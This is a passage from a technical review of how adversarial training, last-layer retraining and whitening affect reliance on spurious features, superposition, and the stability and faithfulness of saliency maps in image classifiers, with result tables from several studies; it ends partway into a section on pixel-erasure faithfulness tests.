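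The effect of training against an $\ell_\infty$ attack depends on which feature separates the classes better. Suppose both features have the same noise, with a mean of 2 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious one. An attack with a budget of 0.5 lowers the means to 1.5 and 0.5. The core feature loses a quarter of its signal and the spurious feature loses half, so a classifier trained against the attack should rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature has the larger mean, the classifier should rely more on the spurious feature instead.

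In the full analysis, $\ell_\infty$ attacks lowered accuracy on balanced data when the spurious correlation was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate. They could raise accuracy when the core feature was easier to separate, or for a wide range of separabilities when the correlation was moderate. The $\ell_2$ attacks did not consistently improve accuracy. Experiments on artificial data with two features showed the same pattern, including when Wang and colleagues used standard adversarial training.

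This could explain why Moayeri and colleagues got mixed results with $\ell_\infty$ networks, but it doesn't predict which networks will improve. That would require measuring how separable birds and backgrounds are in real photographs, which Wang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Their theoretical results also use a budget of 0.01, which is very small compared with the feature means of 0.5 to 3.

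### Retraining only the last layer

In the Waterbirds training set, the two groups with matching backgrounds contain 3,498 and 1,057 pictures, while the two mismatched groups contain only 184 and 56. Group methods give the small groups more influence. Researchers judge these methods by worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately.

A higher worst-group accuracy could come from better features or from better use of existing ones. The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations below it,

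$$\text{score}(x)=\sum_k w_k\,h_k(x)+b ,$$

where $h_k(x)$ might respond to webbed feet or to waves. A method can change the activations $h_k$, the weights $w_k$, or both.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first checked whether networks learn features of the birds under ordinary training. They took ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on versions of Waterbirds that varied in the share of birds on matching backgrounds. They tested the networks on the normal test images and on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

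| Matching backgrounds in training | Normal test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised birds about equally well when there was no background to mislead them. Even the network trained on Waterbirds without any mismatched birds could distinguish the two kinds of bird.

Kirichenko and colleagues then developed Deep Feature Reweighting, which uses these features without changing them. They train the whole network in the ordinary way, then discard its last layer and freeze the rest. Next, they build a small balanced set from held-out pictures by keeping every picture from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. They then fit a new last layer to the frozen network's activations on these pictures, using logistic regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty that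 sets many of the weights to zero. They build ten random balanced sets this way, fit a last layer on each, and average the weights.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. Average accuracy, weighted by the mix of groups in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the model gave up the background, which indicates the right class in most of those pictures. On CelebA, where the task is recognising blond hair and only 1% of the training pictures show blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

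A harder test used networks with no earlier training on ImageNet and "dominoes", pictures with a handwritten digit on top and a harder image below. The lower image determined the label, but the digit usually matched it. When the digit matched in 99% of examples, a new last layer could recognise cars and trucks in the lower half almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When it always matched, training a new last layer no longer worked for cars and trucks, although it still worked when the lower images were other digits or clothes. A spurious cue that always matches the label and is much simpler than the core feature can therefore prevent a network from learning the core feature well.

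Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the problem is in the last layer's weights and not in the features, but one of their own results suggests that the features are also part of the problem. Retraining the last layer on stylized images raised a ResNet-50's shape preference from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on them gave 81%.

### Do group methods improve the features?

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to compare the features that different training methods produce. If group DRO gives a network better features of birds than standard training does, that network should keep its advantage after both networks get a new last layer trained on the same balanced data. On Waterbirds, the advantage disappeared.

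| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

They also ran tests on faces, satellite photographs, chest X-rays and two kinds of text, using simpler reweighting methods as well as group DRO where group labels were available. Once they retrained the last layer, no method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points on any dataset. The best group DRO networks gained almost nothing from the retraining, which suggests that their last-layer weights were already close to the best available.

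This is strong evidence that group methods mainly improve the weights, but the Waterbirds results support it less than they appear to. Izmailov and colleagues gave a new last layer to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained it on Waterbirds. A larger network with more pretraining reached 94.0% without Waterbirds training and 94.3% with it. Its pretraining data included many of the same kinds of bird, so it had little left to learn from Waterbirds.

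They therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On the other image datasets, training on the task did improve the features. The choice of architecture and pretraining made a large difference. A ResNet-50 starting from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and satellite photographs even after retraining.

### Activations that mix lesions with patches

The case for reweighting is weakest when one activation responds to both core and spurious features, because a weight can only scale the whole activation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such activations in a classifier of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data had coloured patches on the nearby skin, and none of the malignant ones did. To build a balanced set for retraining and testing,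 they added patches to some images of malignant lesions.

| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After retraining, the network caught many more malignant lesions but mistook many more benign ones for cancer. Accuracy on both classes was much higher with a patch than without one, which would be surprising if the network no longer relied on patches. One possible explanation, which Le and colleagues did not test, is that the new last layer learned to tell artificially added patches from real ones, a difference that would reveal the label in the balanced set.

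Le and colleagues examined single units with activation maps, which show where in a picture a unit responds. Some units responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining mostly sorted these correctly. A third kind responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Retraining gave some of these mixed units large weights. They caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the result comes from one dataset. The result is a reason to doubt that retraining the last layer always removes the reliance on a spurious feature, even when worst-group accuracy rises sharply.

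Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, found similar mixing by changing the pictures instead of reading maps. They used dominoes with a digit in one part and a CIFAR-10 picture in the other, replaced one part at a time, and measured how much the network's output changed. If $E_{\text{core}}$ is the change from replacing the CIFAR-10 picture and $E_{\text{spu}}$ the change from replacing the digit, their score is the average of

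$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}\times 100\%.$$

This measures reliance on the digit directly. The score was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after retraining the last layer. It was 95.6% for a network trained on data where the digit carried no information about the label, so retraining removed less than half of the excess reliance.

Chew and Wang trace the problem to average pooling, a step just before the last layer of many image networks. Each channel holds a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. Within this grid, some activations respond to the digit and others to the CIFAR-10 picture. Average pooling turns the grid into a single number, so the last layer cannot separate the two. Chew and Wang replaced the average with a small attention module that learns which regions to count, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced data.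 The score rose to 95.2%.

They also compared methods on networks trained from random weights, which removes the benefit of pretraining. The table shows accuracy on the groups where the spurious correlation fails. UrbanCars has more than one spurious cue.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Group DRO | New last layer | New pooling and last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
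| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

On Waterbirds, a new last layer helped much less than it had in the pretrained networks, and group DRO did better than either kind of retraining. The comparison is rough because the architectures and measures differ, but it supports Izmailov and colleagues' warning that pretraining supplied most of the bird features.

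The attention module is a form of reweighting, since it keeps the features frozen and changes only how much each region counts. Its success suggests that ordinary networks contain more usable information about core features than the last layer can use. The module helped little when the core and spurious features covered the same pixels, as with coloured digits. Chew and Wang also found that both kinds of retraining worked better when the network had first been trained with a method designed to improve its features, so feature quality also matters.

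### Balance and scale

Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data helps even when that data has the same imbalance as the training data. If so, part of the benefit must come from something other than balance. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected neural collapse, in which a network maps all training examples of a class to nearly the same activations. Held-out examples would not collapse, so they might give the new layer better information. But the training activations had not collapsed even after three times the normal amount of training.

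Hill and colleagues then varied the sizes of the small groups, from 5% of the size of the large groups to equal size, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were worse balanced. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a network trained from the start with the same balance.

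Most of the apparent exceptions involved hidden balancing. For example, the usual Waterbirds validation set is better balanced than the training set, and some methods give extra weight to examples that the first network misclassifies, many of which come from small groups. These results support the view that retraining works by changing the last layer's weights, and they show that the new weights depend mainly on which examples the layer is retrained on.

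Balance is not the only way to change the weights, however. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, changed the scale of the activations instead. Training a last layer usually includes a penalty on the squared weights. They showed that this penalty is equivalent to

$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j} ,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the activations along direction $j$, $v_j$ measures how strongly the classifier uses that direction, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. A direction with a variance of 100 costs only a hundredth as much to use as one with a variance of 1. If backgrounds produce large differences in the activations and birds produce small ones, the penalty favours backgrounds.

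Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which removes this preference. Holstege and colleagues analysed it on artificial data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature. With many noisy features and examples, their formula gives a weight of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.004 for the spurious one. Even with its larger values, the spurious feature contributes only about 2% as much as the core feature.

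On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points without any group labels. It also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on a text dataset where negation words are the spurious cue. The method assumes that spurious features have a large variance, which Holstege and colleagues suggest may not be true of negation words.

The Waterbirds result qualifies the conclusion of Hill and colleagues, because whitening improved the weights without making the groups more balanced. It also suggests a similarity with the linear model of adversarial training, in which a spurious feature with large values could remain useful under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Here, a feature with large values is attractive even without an attack, though the values are activations deep inside the network rather than inputs.

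### Robust accuracy can reward a shortcut

A spurious feature can make a network harder to attack even without adversarial training. Moayeri and colleagues tinted the pictures in CIFAR-10 by raising one colour channel by a quarter of its range. At the most extreme, 95% of the pictures in five classes were redder and 95% of those in the other five were greener. They trained ordinary networks on these pictures, then attacked the networks using test pictures with the same pattern of tints. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, and their accuracy rose by up to four times as much under attack as it did without one.

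The tint changes a colour value by about 64 steps out of 255, so an attacker limited to 8 steps cannot remove it. It still narrows the choice to five classes while the attacker disrupts fainter features. Relying on the tint therefore raises robust accuracy on such test data, but it would cause errors if someone swapped the colours.

A lake behind a bird can have the same effect, since no small pixel change turns the lake into a forest. Moving the bird to a forest lies outside the threat model, but group methods prepare for that change. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget can therefore increase reliance on the lake. Balanced retraining reduces that reliance but does not make the remaining bird features harder to attack. The two methods do not always conflict, since some $\ell_\infty$ networks had smaller background gaps than ordinary networks.

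Combining the two methods would help show how adversarial training affects the features. In their Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues trained the final layers on biased data, so the larger gaps could come from poorer bird features or from final-layer weights that favour the background. If new final layers trained on balanced data closed the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary networks, the weights would be the main cause. If the adversarially trained networks still did worse than ordinary ones on birds with mismatched backgrounds, they had probably lost some of the features needed to recognise the birds.

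## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Some units in the skin-lesion classifier responded to both patches and lesions. One possible reason for such mixed units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Some researchers think superposition causes adversarial examples, and that adversarial training makes networks easier to understand by reducing superposition.

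Mixed units alone don't prove superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that perpendicular features also produce mixed units if their directions don't line up with the units.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network needs three features: horns, wings and wheels. It can store them in three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

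$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The cosine of 120 degrees is $-0.5$, so $v_1^\top v_2=-0.5$, and the same holds for the other pairs. If the features have strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, the layer's activations are $h=a_1v_1+a_2v_2+a_3v_3$. A later layer reads off the horns by projecting $h$ onto $v_1$, which gives

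$$v_1^\top h=a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3 .$$

Adding wings or wheels therefore lowers the reading for horns, an effect known as interference.

A picture with only horns, at strength 1, gives readings of 1, $-0.5$ and $-0.5$. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so all three are correct. A picture with both horns and wings, each at strength 1, gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. If such pictures are rare, the network can represent a third feature with little added error.

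An attacker can create the rare combination on purpose. Suppose the network outputs "cow" when the reading for horns is above 0.5, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3. In a layer with three perpendicular directions, weakening the horns from 1 to 0.7 would not change the output. In the two-dimensional layer, the attacker can also add 0.3 of wings and 0.3 of wheels, which lowers the reading for horns to $0.7-0.15-0.15=0.4$, so the network no longer outputs "cow". The readings for wings and wheels are still zero after the ReLU.

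The problem grows as more features share the same number of dimensions. If $M$ feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget can move a reading $\sqrt{M/m}$ times as far as with perpendicular directions. That is 1.2 times as far for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 times for 100 features in 20.

If attacks work this way, adversarial training should lead a network to store fewer features or arrange them with less overlap. Its units should then respond to fewer unrelated things and be easier to interpret. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the hypothesis also explains other observations. Attacks would look like noise because they push many features that have nothing in common except an overlap with the target. Robustness would reduce accuracy because a network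 with less superposition has room for fewer features.

### Toy networks

The hypothesis comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which tested it on small networks whose features are known. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment with a more standard gradient attack. Their networks take in 100 numbers, each of which counts as one feature, compress them into 20 hidden units and try to rebuild them:

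$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

A feature the network stores has a column of length about 1 in $W$, and a feature it drops has a column of length about 0. The sum of all squared weights, divided by the 20 dimensions, is therefore roughly the number of stored features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis controlled this number by varying sparsity, since a network can store more features when each is usually absent. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time.

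An attack here is a change to the input, 10% as long as the average input, chosen to make the network's reconstruction as wrong as possible. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features had paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In an example that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference on average as the robust one.

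The robust networks also withstood attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable to attack than others, so the amount of superposition is only part of the explanation.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* examined which features adversarially trained networks drop. It made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, to represent robust and non-robust features. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features, even where ordinary training kept all 100. The setup makes this match less surprising. The strong features were 30 times as large, so under squared error, losing a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much error as losing a strong one. The four sparsity levels also came from the range where adversarially trained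 networks consistently drop more features than ordinary ones.

### Sparse autoencoders on robust image classifiers

To estimate the features in a real image classifier, researchers use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large set of directions $d_1,d_2,\dots$ and rebuilds each activation vector $h$ from a few of them:

$$\hat{h}=\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad\text{with at most } k \text{ of the } z_i \text{ not zero}$$

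Training a sparse autoencoder reduces the error $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ between a network's activations $h$ and their reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which combines a few learned directions. Each direction is meant to represent one feature. If a network represents many overlapping features, a reconstruction from a few directions should be less accurate.

Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18s that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the four main stages, with eight times as many directions as the layer had channels and with $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32. At a given $k$, the autoencoders consistently had lower errors on the more robust networks, though the errors were published only as a graph. A difference in the overall size of the activations can't explain this, because they rescaled each network's activations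 first.

They describe reconstruction error as a proxy, since no direct measure of superposition exists for real networks. They could not think of another change that would lower the error, but they acknowledge that one might exist. One possibility is that the activations of robust networks vary mainly in a few directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. They also acknowledge that adversarial examples may have several causes.

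Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active on 100,000 images. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under a PGD attack, but only to 128 under a weaker, single-step attack. In the other layers, PGD raised the count by 12% to 39%. Attacks that exploit interference should activate extra features, so the result fits the hypothesis. A comparison with random noise would strengthen this evidence, because an autoencoder may need more features for any unfamiliar input.

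### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders differently. They added up how strongly each autoencoder feature was active over many inputs and divided by the total for all features, which gives each feature a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

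$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F=4$. If one has 97% of the activity and the others have 1% each, $F$ is about 1.2. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons $N$ gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means features have to share neurons. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated with the reference value at 0.94.

Bereska and colleagues then used PGD to adversarially train networks of many sizes on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes for the first two datasets. If adversarial training always reduced superposition, the count should have fallen in every case.

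With two classes, robust training generally raised the feature count, to as much as twice its value under ordinary training. With ten classes the count tended to fall, by up to 60%, and it fell further for clothes than for digits. The effect also depended on network size. Networks with one hidden layer of only 8 units or filters lost features on every task, while those with 512 units or 64 filters gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late ones. In a version a quarter as wide, the growth in the late layers disappeared.

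Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those with little capacity for their task drop features. They found exceptions they can't explain. With three classes, for example, mild adversarial training raised the number of features and stronger training lowered it.

They present the result as evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, but it may not be. They report feature counts relative to those of ordinary networks, so a doubling doesn't show whether there were more features than neurons. A wide network could add features and still give each one its own direction. The finding does contradict the simpler claim that robust networks always have fewer features.

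The two studies' results agree for networks with little spare capacity. The toy networks of Gorton and Lewis had five times as many features as hidden units, and ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is a hard task for a ResNet18. A ResNet18 has much more spare capacity on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where Bereska and colleagues found that the number of features rose in the late layers. The different results could be due to the difference in tasks or the difference in measures. A network might spread its activity over more features even as that activity becomes easier to reconstruct from a few features at a time. Applying both measures to the same networks would help to settle this.

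### Is overlap the cause?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked with classifiers in which they could control the overlap. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The right answer is therefore known even after an attack. The network maps the inputs to $m$ hidden dimensions with a matrix $W_e$ and scores each class $c$ with a direction $w_c$. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, the best change for raising class $b$ over class $a$ is

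$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_b-w_a) .$$

Inputs for a third class also change if that class's direction overlaps with $w_b-w_a$. The changes PGD found closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attempts fooled the network without also changing the right answer. With only two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 76% for four classes and 11% for eight.

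Compression could also explain these results. According to *Trust but Verify* (2019), any classifier that compresses its input enough will be fragile, and widening a layer reduces compression along with overlap. Stevinson and colleagues reply that two networks can compress equally and still require different attacks if their features are arranged differently. This shows that the arrangement determines which attacks work best, but it doesn't show that compression without overlap would be safe.

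They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how far it shifted the scores of the eight classes other than the original and new answers. They then correlated these shifts with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. "Damaged images" are those with blur, noise, weather effects and similar corruptions.

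| Dimensions for 10 classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged images | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlations suggest that overlap shapes the attacks when the layer is narrow. Stevinson and colleagues point out that accuracy on damaged images rises with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack barely changes, so a general lack of capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability. But the last column also casts doubt on superposition as the main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, yet the network remained almost as easy to attack. Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, but this experiment didn't measure it.

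In another test, they left out the narrow layer and increased weight decay instead. The activations then varied mainly in 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This casts some doubt on reconstruction error as a measure of superposition, because activations that vary in fewer directions should be easier to reconstruct, yet the signs of interference became stronger.

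Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. Shi and colleagues, who reviewed all three studies in September 2026, similarly consider the link well supported in controlled examples, but consider it unresolved how common or necessary the mechanism is in deep networks generally. A decisive experiment would be to change the overlap inside a trained classifier, keeping its accuracy and width the same, and then attack it. Gorton and Lewis say they had no method for doing this in real networks.

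### Less overlap and features that people can name

Even where robust training reduces overlap, people may not recognise the remaining features. Neither reconstruction error nor the entropy count depends on what the features look like.

A more relevant measure is the Monosemanticity Score, which *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses for sparse autoencoders on image models. It measures the similarity among the images that activate a feature most strongly. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Bereska and colleagues compared robust and ordinary networks this way. Good scores would also need a baseline, because Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values but which still scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

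The unit labels from Network Dissection provide mixed evidence. The robust AlexNet's units matched slightly fewer concepts each, as one would expect with less overlap, but robust networks also had fewer object detectors. Bereska and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that robust networks may be easier to interpret for a different reason: richer and more human-like features replace shortcuts.

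In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) asked whether lower reconstruction error makes a network's computation easier to trace. Elimadi used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, because researchers had already studied how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Elimadi further trained copies of the model on the same text, some with attacks on the numerical codes for the words and some without. Every copy still completed more than 99% of these sentences correctly.

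The reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the main robust copy than for the ordinary one, and 26% fewer autoencoder features were active at the relevant words. Robust copies also had more of their activation variance concentrated in a few directions. Elimadi takes this as confirmation that the activations are simpler, but it could also mean that they are easier to reconstruct regardless of how much their features overlap.

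Elimadi then counted how many of the 32,491 connections between the model's parts were needed to reproduce a given share of the model's preference for the right name.

| Share reproduced | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needed far fewer connections for a nearly complete account of the behaviour, but it was no easier to trace for a rough one, and at 70% it needed about twice as many. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust copies and with a second collection of training text. This is the most direct evidence so far that robust training can simplify a computation as well as the activations, though it comes from one small model and one task. Elimadi counted the connections but did not examine whether people could explain what they do, and working through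 2,000 of them would still take a long time.

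## Explanations of robust models: clarity, stability and faithfulness

People who want to understand one of an image classifier's answers are more likely to look at a saliency map than to trace thousands of connections. Robust training changes these maps even when nobody is attacking the network. The maps usually look clearer and change less when the picture is noisy, but it is less certain that they show more accurately what the network uses.

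### How clear the gradients are

Researchers mostly judge clarity by eye. Ganz, Kawar and Elad note in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023) that there is no quantitative measure of perceptually aligned gradients. The usual test is still to follow the gradient towards some class and look at the resulting picture, as Tsipras and colleagues did.

Kaur and colleagues ran this test on a ResNet-50 with randomised smoothing, which replaces a network $f$ with its average output on noisy copies of the input:

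$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)]$$

With an $\ell_2$ budget of 40, the altered ImageNet pictures took on recognisable parts of the target class. A high noise level $\sigma$ tended to produce one coherent object, while a low level produced scattered parts. Images built from random starting points often lacked overall coherence; one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

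Some of this clarity comes from the averaging itself. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] ,$$

and the right-hand side is what SmoothGrad computes for the original network $f$. The same map is therefore the exact gradient of the smoothed classifier and a cleaned-up gradient of the network inside it. Kaur and colleagues also trained the inner network on noisy pictures, which may have changed its features, so averaging is probably not the whole explanation.

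*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* shows that a network can have clear gradients with little robustness. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only 1/255 had clear gradients and was as accurate on clean images as an ordinary network (91%). Under an attack of 8/255, its accuracy was only 4.5%, compared with 47% for a network trained with a budget of 8/255.

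The same paper includes a less subjective test, on photographs of birds. It used each network's activation map to draw a box around the bird, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped enough with one drawn by a person. An ordinary ResNet-50 was correct on 60% of the photographs. Adversarial training with the smallest budget raised this to 78%, but a budget four times as large raised it only to 70%.

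This test measures plausibility. If a network recognised ducks partly by the water around them, it would score lower for a map that correctly included the water.

### Two kinds of stability

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity, stability and faithfulness on the same networks. They began with a one-layer model, $f(x)=H(w^\top x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$, so the maps for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ by at most

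$$\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\| .$$

The map is stable if the weights are small and the slope of $H$ changes slowly. Adversarial training does not directly limit how quickly that slope changes, and the bound does not cover the deep networks in the experiments.

Those networks classified Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset, Bhusal and colleagues trained an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one with an extra smoothing block. The block takes the activations $A$ near the start of the network, blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal G_\sigma$, mixes the channels and adds the result back:

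$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

They then computed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients for 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index. For a map of four pixels, the index is 0 if all the scores are equal and 0.75 if only one pixel has a nonzero score. The maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows.

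Bhusal and colleagues tested stability by adding input noise that did not change the network's answer, then comparing the old and new maps with a standard measure of image similarity. Ordinary networks had the least stable maps on every dataset. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and the smoothing block increased their stability further, most of all on ImageNette. They published these results only as graphs.

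The other kind of stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output. If $\phi$ is the map and $z$ the list of class scores, relative output stability is

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)} ,$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby images that get the same answer, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, lower values mean a more stable map. The table gives the results in the order ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with smoothing. Its last column is a faithfulness score, for which higher is better.

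| Dataset and map | Sparsity | Relative output stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
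| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 / 0.66 / 0.67 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and worsened output stability in all six rows. Sparsity changed least on ImageNette, where the network was also barely robust. The network's accuracy under attack rose only from 2% to 12%, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 71%.

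In this table, smoothing restored output stability less fully than Bhusal and colleagues say. It recovered most of the loss in some rows but almost none for plain gradients on CIFAR-10, and stability never returned to the ordinary network's level. A second table gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would beat the ordinary network, but the paper does not explain the difference. Other filters sometimes did better. With a median filter, plain gradients on Fashion-MNIST scored 10.01, though Integrated Gradients got worse, at 11.94.

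I would also be careful about reading the higher scores as maps that fluctuate more.

 

The formula divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores, and adversarial training makes those scores change less. Suppose a small change to a picture alters an ordinary network's map by 20% and its scores by 2, and a robust network's map by 10% and its scores by 0.5. The robust network's map changed half as much, but its result is twice as bad (0.2 against 0.1).

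The formula also divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original score, so a change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one from 0.5 to 1. Because sparse maps have many pixels near zero, part of the apparent trade-off between sparsity and output stability may come from the measure.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

The faithfulness scores in the table come from ROAD, a version of the erasure test that replaces the erased pixels with noisy estimates based on nearby pixels. A higher score means the network's output fell further when the top-ranked pixels were removed.

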